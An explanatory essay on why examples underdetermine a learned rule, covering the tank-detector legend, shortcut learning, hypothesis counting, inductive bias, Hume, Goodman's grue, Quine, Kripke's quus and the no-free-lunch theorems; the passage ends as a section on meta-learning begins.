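# How much a machine learning model can infer from examples alone

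## What learning a concept from examples involves

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, people give a program examples together with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers match. An example might be a photograph, an email or a patient's record. The right answer is called a label, such as "tank", "spam" or "responded to the drug". Labels don't include the reasons an answer is right, so a program can match every label and still have learned something other than what people intended.

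The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart printed a version of this story in 1992, which Jeff Kaufman reproduces in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). In their version, the army wanted a neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. (A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. Training gradually changes the strengths of the connections so that the output moves towards the label.) The researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks, trained the network on some of the pictures, and found that it also sorted the pictures they had kept back. Then they took new pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Eventually someone noticed that the sun had been out in all the original pictures with tanks and behind cloud in all those without. The network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

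### Where the story comes from

The events in the tank story probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions told by writers and speakers between 1992 and 2017 and found that almost every detail varies. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet, or plywood. The cue the network picked up is cloud, shadow, the time of day, or differently developed film. No version traces back to a participant's report. The Dreyfus brothers themselves called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book the same year without that qualification, as Kaufman noticed.

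The story about the tank-detecting network most likely began with a question from an audience. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said he was its source in an email that appears in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where the speaker described a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might merely have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked. Branwen conjectures that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal remembered that project as successful enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and a related 1962 report describes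 a processing step that removes overall brightness from the images.

Branwen would rather people stopped telling the story, and reasonably objects that a myth doesn't show how common or serious the fault is. The story is useful only as an illustration of how one set of examples can fit two concepts, not as evidence of how networks behave.

### Predicting more of the same

The researchers in the story guarded against memorisation by holding back some of their photographs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version in *Magical Categories* (2008), which swaps the weather so that the tanks are under cloud, has 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. The researchers trained the network on 100 of these (the training set) and held back the other 100 (the test set). A network could get all 100 training photographs right by storing 100 separate answers, but it would then have no basis for classifying a new one.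 Success on the test set rules that out.

If researchers randomly split one set of photographs into training and test examples, any pattern that runs through the whole set, such as the weather, will appear in both parts, and a network that relies on that pattern will pass the test. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, meaning that the same process produced each of them independently. A good test score is evidence that the network will do well on more cases of the same kind. It doesn't establish whether the network has learned the intended concept, which is the rule that the people who chose the examples wanted it to learn.

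*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied. At least three rules would have worked for the original arrangement: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would go by shape, but the network went by position, and nothing in its training data showed that this was wrong.

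Position is a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Sunshine is the shortcut in the tank story. A shortcut does no harm until the learner meets different kinds of cases from those in training, as it did with the army's second batch of photographs. This difference is called a distribution shift.

### Two kinds of photograph, sixty-four rules

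In a small enough case, we can work out exactly how much the examples leave open. Suppose photographs differ only in whether each of three features is present: a tank, sun and snow. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of photograph. The training examples include two of these kinds. Photographs with a tank and sun but no snow are labeled "yes", and photographs with none of the three features are labeled "no".

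A hypothesis is a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible input, so here it is a list of eight answers. There are 2^8 = 256 such lists. A hypothesis is consistent if it gives the right answer on every training example. The training examples fix two of the eight answers and leave the other six free, so 2^6 = 64 hypotheses are consistent. The table shows four of them.

| Photograph | Training label | "Tank" | "Sun" | "Tank or sun" | "Tank or snow, not both" |
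|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tank, sun, no snow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no tank, no sun, no snow | no | no | no | no | no |
| tank, no sun, no snow | unseen | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no tank, sun, no snow | unseen | no | yes | yes | no |
| tank, sun, snow | unseen | yes | yes | yes | no |
| tank, no sun, snow | unseen | yes | no | yes | no |
| no tank, sun, snow | unseen | no | yes | yes | yes |
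| no tank, no sun, snow | unseen | no | no | no | yes |

The four rules agree on the first two rows and differ in the rows below. Of all 64 surviving rules, 32 give "yes" and 32 give "no" for any unseen kind of photograph. This even split is one case of a general counting result that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland state in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). This situation, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about new cases, is called underdetermination.

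A million more photographs of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of the 64 rules, because all of them already give the right answer on such photographs.

A single photograph of a new kind is more useful than the million. A photograph of a tank on a dull day without snow, labelled "yes", removes 32 rules, including "sun". One of an empty wood in sunshine without snow, labelled "no", removes 16 more. The remaining 16 rules differ only on photographs with snow. Those differences don't matter if the army will use the system only where it never snows, but they would matter a good deal in a snowy country such as Finland.

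There are far more possibilities with real photographs. Yudkowsky calculates that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which gives 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. Training can never cover more than a tiny fraction of the images. He also points out that the image file has no extra bit marking it as a positive example. A photograph of a sunlit tank is an equally good positive example of "tank" and "sun", and which of these is correct depends on what the user wants.

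However, the count of 64 includes every consistent rule equally, even rules that no person would seriously consider. It would be the right basis for odds only if a learner chose among those rules with equal probability, which no practical learner does.

### Ways to tell a learner what matters

Inductive bias is anything other than fit to the examples that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in much the same way in 1980. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any would have no basis for choosing among the 64 hypotheses.

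Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, distinguish the hypotheses a learner can express from the order in which it tries or prefers them. In their toy-block example, a learner sees a small blue cube that stays put on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that describes blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that describes them by shape may conclude that cubes are stable. Both rules fit the two examples, but only the learner that describes blocks by shape correctly predicts that a small blue sphere will roll.

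Choosing the features is thus one way for people to tell a learner what matters. In the tank case, if an engineer corrects every photograph for brightness, the learner can no longer tell whether the sun was out. That leaves four kinds of photograph, two of which are covered in training, and cuts the number of rules that fit the training photographs from 64 to 4. Another way is to restrict the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses that the learner can choose from. If the class holds just three rules, each of the form "answer yes exactly when this one feature is present", the training photographs eliminate "snow" and leave "tank" and "sun". This restriction cuts the 64 rules to 2 without any new photographs, but it doesn't decide between them. Adding the brightness correction eliminates "sun" and leaves only "tank".

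Restrictions like these help only when they are right. If a class leaves out the intended concept, the learner will miss it, whatever the examples. Preferences can mislead too. Many learners favour simple hypotheses, which is often sensible, but "brighter pixels" is by far the simplest rule that fits the tank photographs, according to an entry on inductive ambiguity at Arbital, a wiki of explanatory articles.

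Earlier training is a third source of bias, and a very large one in current systems. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, usually on large amounts of text or images. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Branwen argues that a modern image network would be considerably less likely to rely on brightness. Engineers routinely standardise the brightness of images or vary it at random, the network's design favours edges and local patterns, and pretraining on a million varied photographs has already taught it many useful shapes before it is trained on any pictures of tanks. Each of these is an inductive bias that people introduced. The argument is a reasonable guess based on how such networks work, not the result of an experiment.

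People can also pass on information that labels alone don't contain. A teacher can choose examples with the rival rule in mind, for instance by photographing a tank in the rain. She can give an instruction in words, such as "mark the vehicles, whatever the weather". She can also attach a reason to each label, such as "yes, because of the gun barrel behind the left-hand tree", to show which part of the picture justifies it. The learner might also ask which concept she meant. Instructions and reasons help only a learner that can connect the words to the pictures, so they also depend on earlier training. With a language model, a program trained to predict text, these methods are often combined. A user may write an instruction and follow it with a few demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour. Demonstrations can be given in the prompt or in training.

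### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

Underdetermination can have two different causes, which retellings of the tank story often confuse. In some versions, Branwen notes, the network fails on photographs held back from the original batch, which means it had memorised its training set. In others, it passes that test but fails on photographs from somewhere else. The first network needed more examples, but more of the same kind would not have helped the second.

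Suppose a photographer goes out in all weathers, so that each of the eight kinds of photograph is equally likely to turn up. After two photographs, the learner knows very little. After fifty, the chance that any of the eight kinds is still missing is about 1 per cent, and once all eight have turned up, only one rule is left. The learner's difficulty was a shortage of examples, which collecting more photographs fixes. The intended concept was identifiable from the start, meaning that unlimited data of the given kind would single it out.

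Now suppose the army exercises only on sunny days and the photographer visits the empty wood only on cloudy ones. The photographs are then ambiguous training data, which means that two or more plausible rules, such as "tank" and "sunny day", give the same answers on all of them. A model cannot identify the concept "tank" from any number of such photographs unless something besides the examples has already ruled out "sunny day".

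Asking for extra labels may not correct a learner's mistake if its current hypothesis determines what it asks about. Arbital gives the example of a system that has settled on brightness as the way to identify tanks and tries to locate the exact boundary. It shows its user meaningless fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who has no idea what is going on, answers "not a tank" each time. These labels are all correct, but the system uses them to refine the wrong rule, concluding that only very bright pictures show tanks.

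Real collections of data often fall somewhere between the two cases. One photograph in a thousand, for example, might show a tank under cloud. If a rule must fit every example, a single exception is enough to rule out "sun", and a larger collection will contain more exceptions. But practical learners have to tolerate a few errors, because people make mistakes when they label things, and a network that relied on the sun alone would still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Whether it learns to use more than the sun to get the last 0.1 per cent right depends on its inductive bias.

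## Philosophical arguments that examples do not fix a rule

The count of 64 rules came from a deliberately tiny world with eight kinds of photograph. Philosophers have argued more generally that no finite set of examples, in any subject, logically settles what to say about the next case. Their arguments differ in whether the learner is trying to find out how nature behaves, what another speaker means by a word, or even what the learner meant by a word in the past.

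### Hume and the next loaf of bread

The usual starting point is David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished Hume before, so when he sees a new loaf of the same colour and texture, he expects it to nourish him too. But he cannot perceive what in bread feeds a body, so for all he knows the new loaf is similar only in appearance. He asks how he gets from "bread like this has nourished me" to "bread like this will nourish me".

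Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither can prove that the future will resemble the past. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, proves a statement by showing that its denial is a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes its course. Anyone can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience always assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to prove this would be circular.

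Hume's conclusion is narrow. He denies that a chain of reasoning takes people from past cases to future ones, but he allows that they may justly make the inference. He doesn't claim that the next loaf is likely to be poisonous, and he writes that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience. He also offers a less convincing argument for his denial. People trust a hundred similar cases far more than one, but if they were using reason, a single case would do as well as the hundred. A statistician would answer that a hundred cases make coincidence less likely. But that answer works only if past and future cases arise in the same way, and relying on that assumption makes the argument circular again.

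Hume attributed our expectations to habit. Critics objected that habit explains why people make predictions but does not justify them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1983) defended Hume in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He argued that even the rules of deduction have no better justification than their agreement with the particular deductions people accept, and that people adjust each to fit the other. If that is enough to justify deduction, then a careful description of how people make predictions is already part of the justification for those predictions. Goodman thought Hume's description was not careful enough.

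### Green and grue

Some regularities produce no expectation. Goodman told his audience that every word they had heard from him came before the final sentence of the lecture, and that he hoped nobody expected this to be true of every word they would hear from him. Hume had said that people project past regularities into the future, but not which regularities they project.

Goodman sharpened the point with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that miners first dig up in 2040 would be grue if it had always been blue.

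| | Examined before 2036 | Not examined before 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Green object | grue | bleen |
| Blue object | bleen | grue |

An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2036, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, these emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalisation predicts that the first emerald dug up after that date will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

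Even a learner who has solved Hume's problem of induction, and knows that the future will resemble the past, cannot tell from past emeralds whether an emerald in 2040 will be green or blue, because each color would continue a different past regularity.

Goodman argues that whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words one starts with. The table can be read equally well starting from either pair. This is his answer to most people's first objection, that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2036 and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the trick.

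The philosopher Richard Swinburne tried to choose between "green" and "grue" by asking how people apply the words. We can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell that it is grue we also need to know the date. When two such predicates give conflicting predictions, Swinburne says we should project the one that doesn't depend on time or place. Rudolf Carnap had made a similar suggestion in the 1940s.

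This is a good reply about emeralds, but it excludes only rules that depend on time or place. For the tank photographs, the rule "tank or snow, but not both" has the same form as Goodman's and depends on neither. It gives the same answers as "tank" on every photograph without snow and the opposite answers on every photograph with snow. Snow plays the role of Goodman's date, but it is visible in the photograph. As in Goodman's example, which rule is simpler depends on the terms one starts with. If "snank" describes a photograph that shows a tank or snow but not both, then for a program whose only features were "snank" and "snow", "snank" would be the simple rule, and "tank" would have to be expressed as "snank or snow, but not both".

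Goodman's own solution favors "green" because people have used it in a great many predictions and "grue" in almost none, which makes "green" better entrenched. Goodman calls a hypothesis supported if some known case fits it, unviolated if no known case contradicts it, and unexhausted if there are still cases to check. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have these three properties today. When two such hypotheses conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other, and people may apply the overriding hypothesis to new cases.

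This solution gives the right result for grue. But it makes the validity of a prediction depend, as Goodman accepts, on "our use of language", and it is fair to ask why emeralds should match the predictions our language favors. Goodman thought no stronger guarantee was available. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to this solution. It is also harder to apply to a learning program, because a network that starts with only photographs has no history of predictions to draw on. Its designers have such a history, and they pass some of it on when they choose "tank" rather than "snank" as a feature for the program.

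### Natural kinds and the ugly duckling

W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, tried to explain the difference between "green" and "grue" by people's sense of similarity. Two green emeralds look more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue. In his view, people generalise over natural kinds, which are groups of things that belong together, and they have an inborn ability to spot them.

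Quine applied the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it ought to support the first, yet a leaf seems to be no evidence about ravens. Quine answered that ravens form a kind and non-ravens don't, so the second statement gets no support from its instances.

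Quine used animal learning as evidence that the sense of similarity is partly inborn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. The reward alone can't explain this, because it came only with the circle. Quine argued that without some earlier sense of which things are more alike, an animal would find everything equally similar and could not form a habit. He suggested that natural selection had favoured the senses of similarity that led to successful predictions.

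Natural selection may explain why people can tell ripe fruit from unripe, but it explains less well how they revise their sense of similarity when they take up a new subject such as chemistry. Philosophers have also had trouble defining a kind in terms of similarity. One proposal required the members of a kind to resemble each other more than any outsider resembles all of them. Goodman pointed out that things with at least two of the three properties red, round and wooden would then form a kind, which isn't what people mean by the word.

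The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that without such an ordering, any two different things are equally similar, a result known as the ugly duckling theorem. With a duckling and two swans, for example, any property divides the birds into those that have it and those that don't, so a property can be treated as a group of birds. Each bird is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groups: the empty one, three with a single bird, three pairs, and all three together. Any two of the birds are together in exactly two groups, their own pair and the group of all three. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

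The same reasoning works for any number of objects, n. A group that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such groups. Just as many groups leave both objects out. Any two objects therefore agree on exactly half of the 2^n possible properties. With the eight kinds of photograph, 128 of the 256 rules give any two kinds the same answer. If all the rules count equally, a new photograph that looks very like a labelled one is no more likely to have the same label than one that looks nothing like it.

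Nobody counts all properties equally. People count "white", for example, but ignore "is either the duckling or the first swan". If we count only "white", which the swans have, and "bird", which all three have, then the swans share two properties with each other and the duckling shares one with each swan. Watanabe's theorem allows this, but it implies that a learner cannot use similarity as a neutral basis for choosing which properties to count.

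Even if we consider only sensible-looking properties, we still have to choose which ones matter. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin noted in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share endless properties, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. A zebra is more like a barber's pole than a horse if stripes count for enough, and how much they should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. The no-free-lunch theorems rest on a similar counting argument about the success of learning algorithms.

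### Pointing at a rabbit

Unlike the colour of emeralds, the meaning of a word depends on how people use it, so someone learning a word has to work out what its speakers have in mind. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and checks the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. People agree when a rabbit is present and disagree when there isn't one.

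None of this settles the translation, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. Pointing at one of these means pointing at the others, so more rabbits won't help. The linguist might point first at the ears and then at the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would favour the whole animal over its parts only if the local expression used in the question means "the same as". If it means something more like "belongs with", a speaker who meant rabbit parts would also say "yes". A translator can keep almost any guess about one word by changing the guesses about others.

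Quine argued that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and that there would then be no fact about which was correct. This conclusion is stronger than underdetermination, and one can reject it while still accepting that pointing and agreement leave several meanings open.

People still learn words from each other, and Quine's account of natural kinds helps to explain why. Their senses of similarity are alike enough that a few examples suffice. A word learner therefore needs less luck than a scientist, because the learner only has to generalise in the same way as the teacher, whether or not the teacher's categories match any deep division in nature. Experiments are needed to determine which assumptions children actually make when they learn words.

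A machine learning system can be in either position. If the label is "responded to the drug", the right answer for a new patient depends on that patient's body, as Hume's depended on the bread. If the label is "spam" or "tank", people decided what counts, and the program has to generalise as they would. A child is born with a sense of similarity like its teachers', but a program shares theirs only as far as its design and earlier training have provided it.

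### Plus and quus

The arguments so far assume that the teacher knows what the word means. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) questions that assumption. Kripke developed the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) but warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version, so philosophers often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it step by step.

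Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quaddition:

x ⊕ y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits this rule as well as it fits addition. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and he doesn't question your arithmetic or your memory. He asks for some fact about you, in your behaviour or in your mind, that made it true you meant addition and not quaddition. The fact must also explain why you *ought* to answer 125.

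The list of past sums can't be the fact that fixes the rule. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that he had only ever given himself a finite number of examples.

The sceptic can raise the same doubt if you reply that you learned a method for adding rather than a list of sums. Suppose the method is to put two heaps of marbles together and count them. You have applied "count" only a finite number of times, so perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when one of the combined heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If you explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. An instruction in words therefore can't by itself give a learner the understanding needed to follow it.

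Another reply is that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer 125. Kripke raises three objections. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to give their correct sum. Some people regularly forget to carry, and we don't say they mean a different function for which their answers are right. Finally, the fact that you would give an answer doesn't make it the answer you should give.

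The sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. Someone could settle Goodman's question about emeralds by looking at the stone in 2036, but if the sceptic is right, no observation could settle what a person means. Kripke's solution, which he credits to Wittgenstein, does not rely on a fact about the individual. It allows people to say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases.

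According to the essay *The Paradox in PU § 201*, most Wittgenstein scholars attacked this reading, objecting that Kripke had left out the second half of the section of the *Investigations* he relied on. In that half, Wittgenstein calls the paradox a misunderstanding. He writes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it.

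The dispute affects what an intended concept is. If Kripke's sceptic is right, the people who chose the examples have no complete rule in mind that covers every strange new case. The right answer would then be whatever competent people would agree on. In practice, this matters most for borderline cases, such as a burnt-out tank or a plywood one. Whether or not the sceptic is right, a learner that has seen only the past sums can't tell addition from quaddition.

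### Assumptions inside learning programs

Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, examine two kinds of learning program and find that each relies on assumptions that its examples don't justify. They therefore disagree with Donald Gillies, who argued that programs' ability to learn from examples refuted Karl Popper's view that science tests bold guesses and never infers laws from observations.

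One example is a robot that learns to find its way to a goal. Its designers said it assumed no knowledge of the world. It learns by changing the weight it gives to three behaviours: heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles, and moving at random. When obstacles stop its progress, it can move more randomly and keep further away from them. That works if the obstacles stand in clusters, because the robot wanders until it gets round them. If they are spread evenly with narrow gaps between them, keeping further away stops the robot from passing through any gap, and it ought to do the reverse. Whoever chooses the learning procedure therefore makes an assumption about the terrain before the robot has moved.

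The other program is ID3, which learns a decision tree, a series of questions about a case's features that ends in "yes" or "no". It puts the features that best separate the training examples near the top and stops growing the tree once it fits those examples. Gillies had relied on programs of this sort. Datteri and colleagues ask what would justify believing that a tree that fits enough training examples will also do well on new ones. If an irrelevant feature happens to separate the training examples well, ID3 puts it near the top. In one study with noisy data, faults of this kind lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 per cent on most of the problems tested.

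More examples may bring more coincidences, so the examples have to be representative as well as numerous. Engineers can check a decision tree against a separate set of examples and cut off branches that don't help, but this assumes that the separate set is representative. Defending the method by saying it has worked well before is circular in the way Hume described, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

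Their alternative uses a stricter definition of inductive bias, also from Tom Mitchell. It is the smallest set of assumptions B such that, for every new case, the learner's answer follows by deduction from B, the training examples and the description of the case. For the tank photographs, B could be the two restrictions that earlier left only "tank", namely that the correct rule uses exactly one feature and that this feature isn't sun. B and the training photographs together imply that a tank on a dull day gets a "yes".

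Every step here is deductive, so a wrong prediction means that either B (the background assumptions) or one of the labels was wrong and has to be revised. The problem of induction becomes the question of whether B makes it reasonable to believe the learner's predictions.

This moves Hume's problem without solving it, as Datteri and colleagues intend. It is still useful because people can sometimes inspect and test B, for example when B is a claim about how obstacles are arranged. It helps less with a large neural network because, although the definition still applies, nobody knows how to write B down in a form that can be checked.

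Other writers focus on what a programmer should do. *Machine learning and the foundations of inductive inference* (1993) argues that machine learning needs more than an answer to the old question of whether observations justify a given rule. The data confirm a great many rules at once, so the designer has to find a way to narrow them down. The paper suggests giving the program background knowledge to reason with, as a tool but perhaps not a solution. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, says that AI has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and natural kinds seem to be among those it should evade.

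### From possible errors to likely ones

It is reasonable to evade these arguments because they show only that examples do not logically imply a rule for new cases. Whenever some cases remain unseen, at least one other hypothesis fits all the examples and gives a different answer on an unseen case. Even when the examples cover every kind of case, as with all eight kinds of photograph, Hume's argument still applies, because the earlier labels do not logically guarantee that the next photograph of the same kind should get the same label.

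The conclusion that examples do not fix a rule holds for every learner, including a child who has learned to add and a network that fails on cloudy days, so it can't explain why one learner does better than another. "Grue" and "sunny day" illustrate underdetermination equally well, but learners aren't equally likely to adopt them. Nobody expects blue emeralds in 2036, and no pupil answers 5 to 68 + 57 because she has learned quaddition, but a simple image classifier might well learn to rely on sunshine. How often a learner settles on the wrong rule depends on which of the hypotheses consistent with its examples it prefers and which new cases it meets, and philosophical argument alone can't establish either.

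## Proofs that no learner can do without assumptions

Philosophers showed that examples never logically settle the next case. Mathematicians have gone further by counting how many of the hypotheses that fit the examples predict each possible answer. The argument in machine learning begins with Mitchell (1980), who argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner with no bias can only repeat its examples.

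Suppose a program keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples and answers only when all those hypotheses agree. The 64 rules that fit the tank photographs agree only on the two kinds of photograph in the training set. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the rules split evenly on every other kind. The program can classify the other kinds only if someone removes some of the rules or gives some of them more weight, and the examples provide no reason to do either.

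### Counting the rules that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general version in a few lines. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the correct labels of m different inputs, where m is less than n. A hypothesis assigns a label to each input, so there are k^n hypotheses. The examples fix m of these labels and leave n − m free, so k^(n−m) hypotheses are consistent with them.

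Choosing a label for any input that the examples don't cover fixes one more entry and leaves n − m − 1 free, so k^(n−m−1) of the consistent hypotheses give that input that label. This number is the same for every label, so each label gets exactly 1/k of the consistent hypotheses. With the photographs, n is 8, k is 2 and m is 2, so, as before, 64 hypotheses are consistent and each label gets 32 of them.

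The proof applies to any learner, however it works, because any prediction for the unseen input is correct for 1/k of the hypotheses consistent with the examples.

Testing on held-back examples doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the labels are "yes" and "no", and a researcher picks a hypothesis at random from all those consistent with the training examples, then tests it on ten new inputs. It has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right. If she keeps drawing hypotheses until one passes, it will have passed by luck, and its answers on the remaining inputs will still be no better than coin tosses. In practice, a good test score is stronger evidence than this because researchers don't draw their hypotheses at random from all the possible ones.

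### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved the best-known results of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning methods by their off-training-set error, which is how often they are wrong on inputs that were not among their examples. This error is the same for every method when averaged over all possible target functions (the rules that might be producing the labels), with each function given equal weight.

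In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts before each one, from the previous mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A prediction method needs an answer for one situation before the first morning, two before the second and four before the third. With seven situations in total, there are 2^7 = 128 possible methods.

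Whichever of these methods is used, each bowl can either match its prediction or not, so one of the eight histories matches all three predictions, three match two of them, three match one, and one matches none. "Expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite of yesterday" both have this record.

The theorems also apply to how researchers choose between methods. In cross-validation, they train each method on part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep the method with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most. According to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse, over all target functions. Since no sensible scientist would use anti-cross-validation, Wolpert concludes that scientists share an assumption about which problems they are likely to meet, though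 nobody has managed to write it down.

The equality holds when an answer is simply right or wrong, but Wolpert (1995) notes that with certain other measures of error, such as squared error, some methods do have an advantage. If the labels are 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives a squared error of (1/2)^2 = 1/4 every time. Always answering 1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1/2. Always answering 1/2 does better only because it is midway between the two labels, and a method that does so learns nothing from its examples.

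People often take the theorems to mean that all target functions really are equally likely. Wolpert rejects this reading and treats the equal weights as a mathematical tool. He puts more emphasis on a formula for a learner's performance, which in simplified form is:

expected accuracy = the sum, over all target functions f, of P(f) × A(f)

Here P(f) is the probability, given the examples, that f is the true function, and A(f) is the learner's accuracy on unseen inputs if f is the true function. The learner affects A(f) but not P(f), so it does well if it is accurate on the likely functions. The sum of A(f) over all functions is the same for every learner, so a learner that gains accuracy on some functions loses it on others.

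### A straight line and a cubic

Usually, one of the consistent rules looks so natural that it is hard to take the others seriously. Ebtekar and colleagues use an example to ask why. The inputs and labels are both whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n and k are both 19. The examples are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0).

There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which makes f(0) = 0. But the following cubic fits the examples equally well:

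g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The arithmetic wraps round at 19, so 19 counts as 0 and 20 as 1. When x is 4, 8 or 11, one of the brackets is zero, so g(x) = x. When x is 0, the brackets multiply to −352. Adding 361, which is 19 × 19, brings this into the range 0 to 18 and gives g(0) = 9.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
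| the cubic g(x) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Learning theorists usually recommend choosing from a small hypothesis class, because a large one is likely to contain rules that fit the examples by accident. Here, the class of all polynomials up to cubics has 19^4 = 130,321 members, and restricting the choice to it reduces the number of functions that fit the three examples from 288 quintillion to 19. Those 19 are x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c running from 0 to 18. Each gives a different answer at 0, so f(0) could still be any of the 19 possible values.

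Restricting the learner to a smaller class of functions does settle the answer, but the answer depends on the class. There are 19^2 = 361 straight lines, and only f(x) = x fits the examples. There are also 361 functions of the form x^3 − 4x^2 + ax + b, but the only one that fits is g, which differs from f on inputs outside the examples.

Nobody would choose the class beginning x^3 − 4x^2 without looking at the examples first, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from g. But if g were the true function, someone who happened to start with that class would learn it, while someone who started with straight lines would not. We can't tell from the three examples whether we have started with the right class. Preferring polynomials of low degree isn't always safe either. That preference would do badly on the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others, even though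 that function is simple.

### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies to meta-learning, where a program learns from many earlier tasks how to approach a new one. The natural defence of straight lines, that they have worked before, relies on the same idea, so the proof applies to it too.

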